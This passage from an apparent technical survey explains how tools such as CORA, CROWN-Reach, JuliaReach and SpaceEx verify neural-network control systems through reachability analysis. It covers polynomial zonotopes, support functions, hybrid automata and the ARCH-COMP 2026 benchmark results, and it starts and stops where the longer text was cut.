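A tool can use fewer boxes by cutting only where it helps. For the navigation robot's standard controller, CROWN-Reach cut one position coordinate into 40 parts and the other into 16, which made 640 boxes. The robot's angle and speed needed no cuts because their starting values are known.

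The number of boxes also depends on how precisely the tool analyses each one. For the TORA controller with ReLU neurons, CROWN-Reach needed 12 boxes and JuliaReach 240. If the method is too imprecise, splitting may not help. With Sherlock, a tool based on work by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), the error on a double pendulum became unmanageable after seven control steps, even when Schilling and colleagues divided each dimension into 30,000 pieces.

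### Better polynomials instead of more boxes

Xie and Alanwar replaced the Taylor polynomial with a *Chebyshev polynomial* to analyse wider boxes. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the centre of a set and can be very inaccurate at the edges, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads the error over the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

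On a TORA controller with sigmoid neurons, Xie and Alanwar made the initial set 82 times wider than in the benchmark. Over the first five control steps, the Taylor enclosure was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev one. It was 2.2 times as wide after eight steps and 3.6 times after nine. After ten, the Taylor enclosure's width was 196 and the analysis failed, while the Chebyshev enclosure's width stayed below 16. With the benchmark's initial set, the two methods agreed to eight digits.

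Splitting the initial set into boxes can make up for the Taylor method's weaker polynomial. On an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor method needed two boxes for an initial set that the Chebyshev method could analyse whole. For wider sets, it needed three boxes to the Chebyshev method's two, and four to its three. These moderate increases depend on the tool halving only the widest dimension each time. If several dimensions need splitting at once, each round of halving can multiply the number of boxes by up to 2ⁿ. The experiments also used difference equations, so they did not include the error of enclosing a differential equation's solution.

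### The quadrotor

The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. The controller, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps.

CROWN-Reach verified this controller by cutting each position coordinate into eight parts and one of the velocities into two, which made 8 · 8 · 8 · 2 = 1,024 boxes. The analysis took 3,466 seconds, or about 3.4 seconds per box. Cutting each of the six uncertain dimensions into eight parts would have made 262,144 boxes and taken ten days at the same rate.

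JuliaReach could not verify the full initial set, but it succeeded in 10 seconds on a set that was 100 times narrower in each of the six dimensions. Covering the full set would require 100⁶, or one trillion, boxes of that size. Verifying them one after another, at 10 seconds each, would take over 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but the method would need far fewer boxes to be practical.

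Computing time depends little on the number of neurons. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, more than twice as many as the quadrotor's, and CROWN-Reach verified the unicycle in 10.5 seconds. But the unicycle has only four state variables, and its initial set is at most 0.05 wide in any dimension, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor.

Enclosing neurons instead of splitting them into cases avoids checking exponentially many activation patterns. When the enclosures become too loose, tools split the initial set, and computation then grows exponentially with the number of uncertain state dimensions. This is usually better, because most controllers have hundreds of neurons but only a few state variables. The growth with dimension also explains why large plants are difficult. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables,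 but nonlinear ones with only tens.

Some methods avoid passing errors from step to step by starting from the initial set for each time they analyse. GoTube does this by solving optimisation problems, but its result holds only with a chosen statistical confidence (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). DeepNNC uses a bound on how much the outcome can change with the initial state (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*). A search based on such a bound may have to evaluate a grid of initial states, which has kⁿ points if there are k points in each of n dimensions.

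The exponential growth in computation is a worst case here too, because a tool that encloses the full initial set tightly enough does not have to split it. Sasaki and colleagues mention CORA splitting the set only for the navigation robot. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. CORA's developers tuned its settings for each benchmark. In 2023, however, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's computed sets for a 12-variable quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs, so they were not valid over-approximations. Sasaki and colleagues report no such problem in 2026.

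## How does CORA verify a system with a neural network in the loop?

CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, reduces the error growth described above by using one type of set, the *polynomial zonotope*, for both the network and the plant. Unlike JuliaReach, it does not have to convert between types of sets at each control step, so it keeps the link between state and control input.

### Sets, operations and plants

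*Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, presents CORA as a MATLAB toolbox for developing new reachability algorithms as well as running existing ones. Every type of set in CORA has the same standard operations, such as multiplying a set by a matrix or adding two sets, so a programmer can write a reachability algorithm once and run it with intervals, zonotopes or polytopes. If a type of set cannot represent the result of an operation exactly, CORA returns an over-approximation. For example, CORA multiplies a zonotope by a matrix exactly but over-approximates the result of squaring its coordinates.

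CORA's reachability algorithms cover linear and nonlinear plants, plants with uncertain parameters, and hybrid automata. CORA can also read models written for SpaceEx, an older reachability tool. Other developers use parts of CORA in their own software. For example, NNV, another verification tool, analyses the neural network and uses CORA for the plant's differential equations, according to the NNV tutorial *Control Systems*.

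Althoff and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the settings and a poor choice can make the over-approximation too large to be useful. CORA can set them automatically for some linear and nonlinear plants.

### Polynomial zonotopes

In an ordinary zonotope, each generator has its own factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors. It consists of all points

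c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1 and the exponents E are whole numbers. The vectors gᵢ are the *dependent* generators, because the same α can appear in several terms. The vectors hⱼ are *independent*, because each β appears only once.

Such a set can be curved. With c = 0 and the terms α(1, 0) and α²(0, 1), it consists of the points (α, α²), which form a piece of a parabola. The set contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1), so it is not convex. Adding the term β(0, 0.1) thickens the curve into a band.

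The shared factors also preserve dependencies. In an example from Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, a quantity has the form

α₁ − α₁α₂² = α₁(1 − α₂²),

which lies between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope has to treat the two terms as unrelated, so its range is [−2, 2].

An earlier format for polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that is 30,045,015 generators. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) introduced a format that stores only the terms that occur. It also gives each factor a permanent identification number, so CORA can match the same factor across two sets.

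Taylor models are a special case of polynomial zonotopes. A polynomial zonotope's independent generators can point in any direction, so they can be rotated exactly, which avoids the wrapping effect that enlarges a Taylor model's box-shaped remainder.

### One layer of the network

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe how to pass such a set through a layer:

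1. Apply the weights and biases. This step is exact.
2. Find a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron's weighted sum.
3. Fit a polynomial to the activation function between l and u.
4. Apply the polynomial to the set.
5. Bound the difference between the polynomial and the activation function, and add it to the set as a new generator.
6. If the set has too many generators, merge some of them.

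In the one-neuron system, the state is x = α, so l = −1 and u = 1. For an unstable ReLU neuron, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest the parabola

g(s) = u(s − l)²/(u − l)²,

which is flat at l, where its value is 0, and reaches the correct value u at the other end. Here it is (s + 1)²/4, the same polynomial that POLAR-Express uses on this interval, and it gives the same upper bound of 0.625 on the next state. Written as a polynomial zonotope, the neuron's output is

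y = 0.25α² + 0.5α + 0.125 + 0.125β

and the next state x − 0.5y is

0.75α − 0.125α² − 0.0625 − 0.0625β.

Step 2 is less precise. Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope for every neuron would take too long, so CORA first encloses it in an ordinary zonotope. The enclosure treats α and α² as unrelated, which raises the upper bound on the next state to 0.75. The set remains as tight, but the next polynomial must fit a slightly wider range than necessary.

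The parabola works well when l and u are about equally far from zero. But for a range from −1 to 9, its error varies by 1.87, about twice as much as the error of DeepZ's straight-line enclosure, which varies by 0.9. A tool can compute several fits and keep the one with the smallest error.

For sigmoid and tanh, Kochdumper and colleagues usually got the best results from *regression*, which chooses the polynomial with the smallest average squared error at ten sample points. Higher-degree polynomials can help considerably. Between −1 and 1, the best straight line differs from tanh by up to about 0.055, and the best cubic by only about 0.005.

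The error bound in step 5 must also hold between the sample points. For ReLU, the difference from a parabola is a parabola on each side of zero, so its extremes are easy to calculate. For sigmoid and tanh, CORA evaluates the difference on a fine grid. Both functions have bounded slopes (the slope of tanh never exceeds 1), so CORA can choose a grid on which the difference changes by at most 0.001 between neighbouring points. Widening the bounds by 0.001 makes them valid everywhere.

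The main computational burden is the growing number of generators. Squaring a set with 100 dependent generators produces up to 5,050 new ones. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore used parabolas only in the first two layers of the ACAS Xu networks and straight lines in the rest.

### Refining the neurons automatically

Ladner and Althoff's method chooses the polynomial degree automatically. It starts by approximating every neuron with a straight line. If the resulting output set touches the unsafe set, the method raises the degree in one layer and computes the output set again. It repeats this until it proves the property or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

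To choose which layer to refine, the method multiplies each neuron's fitting error by its *sensitivity*, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's output. It then refines the layer with the largest combined score. It raises the degree of all neurons in that layer, because the number of generators depends on the highest degree in the layer anyway. It also keeps the tightest bounds on each neuron's input found in any round so far.

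Ladner and Althoff compared six ways of choosing what to refine, using random sigmoid networks. For networks with seven linear and seven activation layers, the combined score gave the smallest output set in nine out of ten cases. Their method was up to a thousand times faster than raising the degree everywhere without reusing bounds.

When CORA approximated the activation functions with only straight lines, the computed set for the competition's closed-loop quadrotor system grew out of control after a few steps. Raising the degree of the approximation once, in the first activation layer, was enough to verify the controller.

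Ladner and Althoff also prove that the computed output set converges to the exact one if the number of rounds and the permitted number of generators grow without limit. This is consistent with the theorem of Mao and colleagues, which concerns convex enclosures. In their L-shaped example, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), every convex enclosure includes the point (0.5, 0.5). Two parabolas in the same factor α are enough to exclude this point, because they allow a to be 0.5 only if x is above 0.41 and b to be 0.5 only if x is below −0.41.

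However, applying a polynomial of degree k to a set with h generators can produce about hᵏ generators. With a limit of one million generators, a layer of degree 2 can accept a set with 1,000 generators, but a layer of degree 3 can accept only 100. CORA has to merge any excess generators, which adds error. In the experiments, this error made the sets explode if refinement continued for too long. Polynomial zonotopes avoid splitting the set, but the worst case is still exponential.

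### From the network to the plant

After a pass through the network, the control input is a polynomial in the same factors α as the state. CORA combines the state and the control input into one set and treats the input as an additional state variable that does not change during the control period:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w), du/dt = 0,

where w stands for disturbances. At the end of the period, CORA drops u from the set and runs the network again.

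If f is nonlinear, the plant analysis replaces it with a simpler function in each short time step. *Linearisation* keeps the constant and linear terms of f's Taylor expansion around a point in the current set. *Polynomialisation* also keeps quadratic or higher terms. Both methods bound the omitted terms over all states the system might enter during the time step, and add this bound as a disturbance. The algorithm finds the bound by guessing and checking, much as Taylor-model tools do for their remainders.

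A pendulum's equation contains the sine of its angle. If the angle is between 0.9 and 1.1 radians, linearising the sine at 1 radian causes an error of at most 0.0045. Polynomialisation also keeps the quadratic term, which reduces the error to about 0.0001. Kochdumper and colleagues chose it because it works especially well with polynomial zonotopes, which can represent the quadratic terms directly.

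### Simulate, confirm, prove

According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA runs the whole verification automatically for most competition benchmarks. It starts with random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA checks the violation by computing the reachable set from that run's starting state alone. This set is usually very narrow. If the entire set is outside the safe set at some moment, the true run is too, despite any numerical errors in the simulation, and CORA reports the system as falsified.

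If no simulated run violates the specification, CORA tries to prove the system safe, starting from the whole initial set. Simulating first saves time, because any attempt to prove an unsafe system safe will fail.

### The adaptive cruise controller

The competition's cruise control benchmark has two cars, one following the other. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration. For both cars, the acceleration a follows the equation

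da/dt = −2a + 2·command − 0.0001·speed²,

where the last term represents air drag. The leading car brakes with a constant command of −2. A network with five layers of 20 neurons computes the command for the car behind every 0.1 seconds.

The leading car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The car behind starts between 10 and 11 metres at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. For five seconds, the distance between them must be at least

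10 + 1.4 · (speed of the car behind).

Four of the six state variables have uncertain starting values, so the initial set needs four factors:

- position of the leading car = 100 + 10α₁
- speed of the leading car = 32.1 + 0.1α₂
- position of the car behind = 10.5 + 0.5α₃
- speed of the car behind = 30.1 + 0.1α₄

The network receives the speed of the car it controls, the distance to the other car, the relative speed, and two constants (the desired speed and time gap). Subtracting the positions gives the exact distance, 89.5 + 10α₁ − 0.5α₃, and the relative speed is 2 + 0.1α₂ − 0.1α₄. CORA passes these expressions through the network's layers to obtain the acceleration command as a polynomial in the four factors, plus independent generators for the fitting errors.

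CORA then adds the command to the state as a seventh variable and computes the motion over the next 0.1 seconds. The plant is almost linear. If a car's speed stays within 0.5 metres per second of the expansion point, linearising the drag term causes an error of at most 0.000025 in da/dt.

To check the requirement, CORA can subtract the required distance from the actual one. At the start, the difference is

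37.36 + 10α₁ − 0.5α₃ − 0.14α₄,

which is at least 26.72 metres. CORA repeats the calculation for 50 control steps, and the computed distance never falls below the required one. The whole verification took 3.176 seconds in 2026, or about 0.06 seconds per control step.

The requirement also leaves room for error. In five seconds, the leading car slows to about 23 metres per second. If the car behind held its speed of 30.2 metres per second, the distance between them would shrink from 79 to about 67 metres in the worst case, while the required distance is just over 52 metres. CORA can therefore verify a controller that behaves roughly like this even if the computed sets are several metres too wide.

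The activation function can affect computing time more than the plant does. In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method's computing times with those other developers had published for their own tools. For a ReLU cruise controller, their method took 2 seconds, JuliaReach took 1 second and Sherlock took 4 seconds. For a tanh controller, their method again took 2 seconds, but two tools that use Taylor models were much slower: POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,512. The tools ran on different computers, but that is unlikely to explain a 150-fold difference. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the difference to the rapid growth of Taylor-model remainders.

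### What CORA does not support directly

CORA's standard procedure assumes a single network that controls a plant described by differential equations. The VerticalCAS benchmark, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead advances in one-second steps and has nine networks, one for each instruction the pilot may have received last, so CORA's developers had to write a separate algorithm for it.

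The CORA team also simplified the pilot's behaviour. After most instructions, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the original requirement covers every choice. The team instead analysed two fixed strategies, as the competition rules allowed. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and in the other, always the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. A "verified" result for one of these strategies does not cover a pilot who reacts differently each time.

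The manual classes neural-network control systems as continuous systems, separate from hybrid automata. The standard procedure therefore also excludes plants that switch between modes, such as a car with a gearbox, although CORA can analyse such plants when no neural network controls them.

### Recent additions

Version 2025 added methods for training networks that are easier to verify, according to Technische Universität München's *CORA v2025* (2024). During training, the network processes whole sets of inputs instead of single points, so that it learns to produce small output sets. The methods work for supervised learning, in which a network imitates given examples, and for reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. For the competition's navigation robot, CORA verified a controller trained with sets in 2.3 seconds. With the standard controller, it had to split the initial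 set repeatedly and took 412 seconds.

Technische Universität München's *CORA v2026* (2025) lists further changes, including support for graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and connections. CORA can now also explain a network's prediction by finding input features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take within given limits. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compute such explanations faster by using simplified networks that they refine step by step.

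To prove that a system reaches its goal, CORA may need to test whether one set contains another. This test is co-NP-hard for zonotopes, so CORA also offers a faster approximate test. Previously, a result of "false" could mean either that the set was not contained or that the test was inconclusive. The new version reports which.

CORA has also become better at analysing single passes through a network. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the version in the 2025 open-loop competition processed many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor and used the unsafe set to narrow down the inputs it had to check. Suppose that in the one-neuron system every next state above 0.7 is unsafe. The ordinary zonotope for the next state, 0.75ε₁ − 0.125 − 0.125ε₂, can exceed 0.7 only if the starting state ε₁ is greater than 0.93, so CORA needs to examine only starting states between 0.93 and 1. The neuron is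 always active there, and the next state is at most 0.5. This proves that all starting states are safe without examining the two halves of the initial set separately.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to much larger networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotope analysis to verify properties of language models, again for single passes without a plant.

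## What can SpaceEx do with a learned component?

SpaceEx is an open-source tool that Verimag's *SpaceEx* page describes as a platform for safety verification. It specialises in plants that switch between modes, which CORA's standard procedure for neural controllers excludes. The differential equations in every mode must be affine, of the form dx/dt = Ax + b plus a bounded disturbance. SpaceEx cannot read a neural network directly, so a user has to translate the network or analyse it with a second tool.

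### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

SpaceEx's models are hybrid automata. Each mode has differential equations and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each transition between modes has a *guard*, the condition under which the system may take it. A transition can also have a *reset*, which gives variables new values.

Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, uses a thermostat as an example. Its only variable is the temperature x, and it has two modes:

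- Heater on: dx/dt = K(ρ − x), with the invariant x ≤ 23.
- Heater off: dx/dt = −Kx, with the invariant x ≥ 17.

The constant K depends on the room and ρ on the heater's power. The heater may switch on when x is at most 18 degrees. It may switch off when x is at least 22, and must do so at 23. A safety proof covers every switching moment that the guards and invariants allow.

With K = 0.5 and ρ = 30, for instance, a room that starts at 20 degrees with the heater on reaches 22 degrees after 0.45 time units and 23 degrees after 0.71. The heater can switch off at any time in between.

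### Moving directions instead of sets

Ben Makhlouf (2016), in *HyReach*, lists three algorithms in SpaceEx: PHAVer, the Le Guernic–Girard algorithm (LGG) and an enhancement of LGG called STC. LGG describes a set by its *support function*, which measures how far the set extends in any direction d:

h(d, S) = the largest value of d·x for any point x in S.

Each direction d in a chosen list gives an inequality, d·x ≤ h(d, S), and the polyhedron these inequalities define contains S. Two directions per variable give a box, and more directions give a tighter shape.

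The method is efficient because a matrix M changes the support function in a simple way:

h(d, MS) = h(Mᵀd, S).

The algorithm finds how far the transformed set extends in direction d by transforming d and measuring the original set in the new direction. If the plant is dx/dt = Ax, each time step of length δ multiplies the state by the matrix e^(δA). The algorithm can therefore measure the set after any number of steps without computing the sets in between.

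This avoids the wrapping effect within a mode. The undamped spring again serves as an example, starting from the square where position and velocity both lie between −1 and 1. After an eighth of a turn, the direction (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), in which the square extends to 1.41. After a quarter turn, it becomes (0, 1), in which the square extends to 1. Both values are exact because the algorithm always measures the original square.

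The algorithm also has to cover the times between steps. Jiang describes a method by Antoine Girard that takes the convex hull of the initial set and its image after one step, then enlarges it by a margin of

(e^(δ‖A‖) − 1 − δ‖A‖) · ‖x‖,

where ‖A‖ measures how strongly A can stretch a vector and ‖x‖ is the greatest distance of an initial state from the origin. For the spring and a step of 0.1, the margin is about 0.007. Multiplying this first segment by e^(δA) again and again gives the later ones. If there is a disturbance, the algorithm adds the disturbance's own extent in each step, because the support function of a sum of two sets is the sum of their support functions.

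### Linear programs and a formula that replaces them

If the initial set is a polytope, its support function in direction d can be computed with a linear program that maximises d·x subject to the polytope's inequalities, Cx ≤ b. SpaceEx solves these programs with GLPK and PPL, according to *Safety Analysis of Hybrid Systems with SpaceEx* (Frehse, Donzé and colleagues, 2011). A system with 100 variables, 200 directions and 1,000 time steps needs 200,000 linear programs. They differ only in the objective, so the simplex method can start each one from the corner where the last one ended.

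A zonotope needs no linear program. With centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, its support function is

h(d, Z) = d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|.

Althoff and Frehse, from the teams behind CORA and SpaceEx, combined zonotopes with support functions because existing support-function algorithms scale badly when the dynamics change between steps. With a fixed matrix, one multiplication turns the direction for one step into the direction for the next. A tool that linearises a nonlinear plant again at each step has to multiply each direction by all the earlier matrices. For 1,000 steps, that takes about 500,000 multiplications per direction instead of 1,000.

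### Switching modes

When a flowpipe reaches a guard, SpaceEx has to intersect the two sets, and there is no equally simple rule for the support function of an intersection. *Towards Efficient Set Representations in SpaceEx* (Frehse, Donzé and colleagues, 2011) therefore combines support functions with polyhedra at mode switches, since intersecting two polyhedra only requires joining their lists of inequalities.

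In the thermostat example, with a time step of 0.1, four segments of the flowpipe touch the guard for switching off. Each could start its own flowpipe in the new mode, and each of those could start several more at the next switch. SpaceEx limits this growth by *clustering*, which means enclosing several sets in one. Here, the single interval [22, 23] covers all four.

SpaceEx also tests whether a new set lies inside the states it has already analysed. From [22, 23], the room cools until the heater switches on somewhere between 17 and 18 degrees. The room then warms to [22, 23] again, which adds no new states, so the analysis is complete and holds for unlimited time. Other automata may keep producing new states forever, since safety is undecidable for hybrid automata in general.

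### Many variables, few modes

According to the tool directory of CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, LGG can analyse systems with over 100 variables, compared with three to five for most other algorithms. Ivanov and colleagues, who developed Verisig, give a figure of a few thousand variables for tools of this kind. Frehse (2015) equates one reachable set with more than 2²⁸ (268 million) simulations of corner cases. A box with 28 uncertain variables has 2²⁸ corners.

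The number of modes is a tighter limit. Frehse and colleagues recommend the support-function algorithm for systems with many variables but few modes. *Guided Search for Hybrid Systems Based on Coarse-Grained Space Abstractions* builds on SpaceEx to search automata with more modes, and its test problems have 400 to 900 modes but only four variables.

### What SpaceEx accepts as a model

A SpaceEx user supplies an XML file with the automata and a configuration file with the initial states, time horizon and algorithm. In *Verifying a Cruise Control System using Simulink and SpaceEx* (2021), for example, the initial speed is between 0 and 2, the horizon is 10 seconds and the algorithm is STC. The computed sets show that the speed settles within 5% of its target of 15.

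The CPS-VO entry for SpaceEx, which draws on the tool's own website, lists models with constant bounds on the variables' rates of change and models with linear dynamics and uncertain inputs. It does not list neural networks, and SpaceEx did not take part in the 2026 closed-loop competition.

### One case per linear region

A ReLU network is affine on each of its linear regions, so a hybrid automaton can represent it exactly. For the one-neuron system, the automaton needs two extra variables, the control input u and a clock τ:

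dx/dt = u, du/dt = 0, dτ/dt = 1, with the invariant τ ≤ 1.

When the clock reaches 1, the automaton takes one of two transitions, both of which set τ back to 0:

- If x ≤ 0, set u to 0.
- If x ≥ 0, set u to −0.5x.

A larger network needs a transition for every linear region, and the unicycle's controller could have billions of regions. Even if only 20 of its neurons were unstable on the states under study, it could have thousands. If each set overlaps two regions at every control step, the number of flowpipes doubles each step and reaches 2⁵⁰ after 50 steps. Clustering can merge them, but merging may make the relation between x and u less precise.

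If the network gives the plant's rate of change directly, each linear region becomes a mode. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use this to analyse nonlinear plants in SpaceEx:

1. Train a small ReLU network N to imitate the plant's equation dx/dt = f(x).
2. Use an SMT solver to check that N(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε everywhere in the region of interest. If the solver finds a point where the error is larger, add this point to the training data and go back to step 1.
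3. Turn each linear region of N into a mode with the equation dx/dt = N(x) + d, where d is any disturbance of size at most ε.
4. Run SpaceEx on the resulting automaton.

Every trajectory of the plant is also a trajectory of this automaton, so a proof that the automaton is safe also holds for the plant. The method verified all six test models in 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow*, which uses Taylor models, verified only two of them, although it was faster on both. Two of the other four have equations whose slope is unbounded at some points, which Flow*'s Taylor models cannot handle.

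The networks had 10 to 28 neurons and produced 6 to 32 modes. The largest network had only 12 modes, out of 2²⁸ conceivable activation patterns. Step 2 took most of the time, but Abate and colleagues also name the number of modes SpaceEx can handle as a limit. Their method uses a network to describe a plant that acts continuously, and a sampled controller with hundreds of neurons is much harder to analyse.

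### A sigmoid as a differential equation

Verisig, the tool by Ivanov and colleagues, avoids linear regions altogether. It uses the fact that the sigmoid's slope depends only on the sigmoid's own value:

dσ/ds = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

To compute σ(s) for a neuron with weighted sum s, Verisig introduces a variable g that starts at 0.5 and follows

dg/dt = s·g·(1 − g)

for one unit of artificial time. At the end, g equals σ(s). For s = 2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

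Each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time, during which the plant's state must stay fixed. The transition to the next mode computes the next layer's weighted sums and resets every g to 0.5. A network with L layers of N neurons needs only L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus a clock and the output.

This translation is exact and has few modes, but SpaceEx still cannot analyse it. The equation multiplies variables of the automaton, s and g, so it is not affine. According to Frehse and colleagues, SpaceEx can simulate nonlinear dynamics but not analyse them. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow* instead, which handled networks with a few hundred neurons per layer. Its running time grew linearly with the number of layers. A mixed-integer method was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

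A user could divide the nonlinear automaton into cells and enclose the dynamics in each cell with an affine equation, a technique called *hybridisation*. But a layer of 20 neurons has 40 variables, and even halving each one's range would make 2⁴⁰ cells, about a trillion.

### Leaving the network outside the automaton

Jiang analyses the network and the plant separately, using an exact method for the network and HyPro, another tool for hybrid systems, to compute the plant's flowpipes. At every control step, the network's output determines which of several affine differential equations the plant follows next.

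For the thermostat, Jiang trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to switch the heater. The simulated runs stayed within the limits, but the computed set fell below the lower limit between times 0.8 and 1.4. If the temperature interval is [17.5, 18.5] and the network switches the heater on below 18 degrees, only the lower half of the interval should warm up. Jiang's method lets the whole interval warm up in one branch and cool down in another, so the cooling branch includes rooms at 17.5 degrees with the heater off.

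The same happened with a model of a nuclear reactor that has two cooling rods. The analysis followed one branch for the first ten control steps but 38 branches six steps later, and the computed set entered the unsafe region at both ends of the temperature range. Neither system was proved safe, even though the network analysis was exact.

SpaceEx could take HyPro's place in such a scheme. It accepts bounded inputs, which are meant for disturbances, so a user could compute the range of the network's outputs separately and enter it as the bounds on an input. This ignores how the control depends on the state, so the computed sets could grow quickly over many steps.

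A joint initial set for x and u would avoid most of this loss. For x between −1 and 1, CROWN's lines give

−0.25x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x.

These inequalities describe a polytope of pairs (x, u). Since u stays constant for one time unit, the next state is x + u. Two linear programs give its exact maximum and minimum over the polytope, 0.5 and −1. However, a separate program would have to analyse the network and restart SpaceEx at every control step, and each restart would enclose the states in a new polyhedron.

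The plant would still have to be affine or nearly affine. The competition's cruise-control plant is close enough. If both cars stay between 23 and 33 metres per second, the air-drag term lies between 0.053 and 0.109, and a user could enter it as another bounded input. Over five seconds, this would widen each car's computed position by about a third of a metre. The sines and products in the equations of a double pendulum or a quadrotor are probably too large to treat this way.

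### SpaceEx files in other tools

A user can also write the plant in SpaceEx's format and verify the controlled system with a different tool. JuliaReach's *SpaceExParser.jl* converts SpaceEx files into objects in the Julia programming language, and the *CORA tutorial* has a section on loading SpaceEx files into CORA. Benchmark collections use the format too. RWTH Aachen's *Thermostat with controller*, for example, is available in both SpaceEx and HyPro formats.

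A SpaceEx model often consists of several automata that run in parallel, such as a controller and a plant. Some tools need a single automaton, so SpaceEx can *flatten* the model by creating a mode for each combination of the automata's modes. RWTH Aachen's thermostat has six controller modes and two plant modes, so flattening it gives up to 12 modes. According to JuliaReach, flattening changes the original model and can cause errors when a user opens the result in SpaceEx's model editor or web interface.

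For a learned controller, the SpaceEx file supplies only the plant, and the user adds the network in CORA. If the plant has a single mode, CORA's standard procedure can verify the whole loop, even when SpaceEx could not. If the plant has several modes, the user has to program the interaction between the network and the automaton, much as CORA's developers did for the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

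## How do the tools perform on shared benchmarks, and what makes a problem easy?

The cruise-control, quadrotor and navigation problems all come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition with a category for neural-network control systems. In 2026, this category had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Each team submitted its tool in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and all tools ran on the same type of 64-core server. The organisers do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues write that the aim is to show the range of existing solutions.

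### Results in 2026

Some benchmarks include several controllers or initial sets, so there are 23 problems in all. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them and CORA 20, and both falsified the same seven. JuliaReach settled 15. The reported results for immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, cover only six. The table shows some of the problems on which the tools differ. A dash means no reported result.

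| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | verified, 9.0 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 66 s | – |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | verified, 4.7 s | verified, 7.1 s | verified, 0.15 s | verified, 0.04 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s | – |
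| VerticalCAS | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 2 verified, 2 falsified | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified | – |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |
| CartPole | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | – | unknown, 7.5 s | – |

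The times are only roughly comparable. For the less robust double pendulum, JuliaReach divided the initial set into 72 boxes and needed about 11 seconds for each. If it analysed them one after another, as it did for TORA, 64 cores could finish in under half a minute, less than CROWN-Reach took. CORA's "unknown" result may also partly reflect its settings, because it stopped after 5.6 seconds here but spent almost seven minutes splitting the initial set of the navigation problem.

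The names of the two pendulum controllers are misleading because the controllers must meet different requirements. The "more robust" one must keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other must keep them between −1.7 and 2.

Unsafe systems were easy for the tools that attempted them. The airplane benchmark has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor, yet three tools falsified it in two to seven seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control steps.

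In VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools solved each problem in less than 0.4 seconds. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending at one of four speeds. The tools verified that the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, is safe under both of the allowed fixed pilot strategies. They showed that the two fastest, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, are unsafe under every strategy they tried.

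However, no network could have passed those two tests. The largest upward acceleration that any instruction allows is a third of gravity's, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the other aircraft and descending at 25.5 feet per second, a pilot who accelerates upward at this rate from the start is 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which is within the forbidden 100 feet.

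All of the networks are small. They have fewer than a thousand neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs.

### Spacecraft docking

No tool has solved the docking benchmark. A spacecraft approaches another one, and for 40 seconds its speed must satisfy

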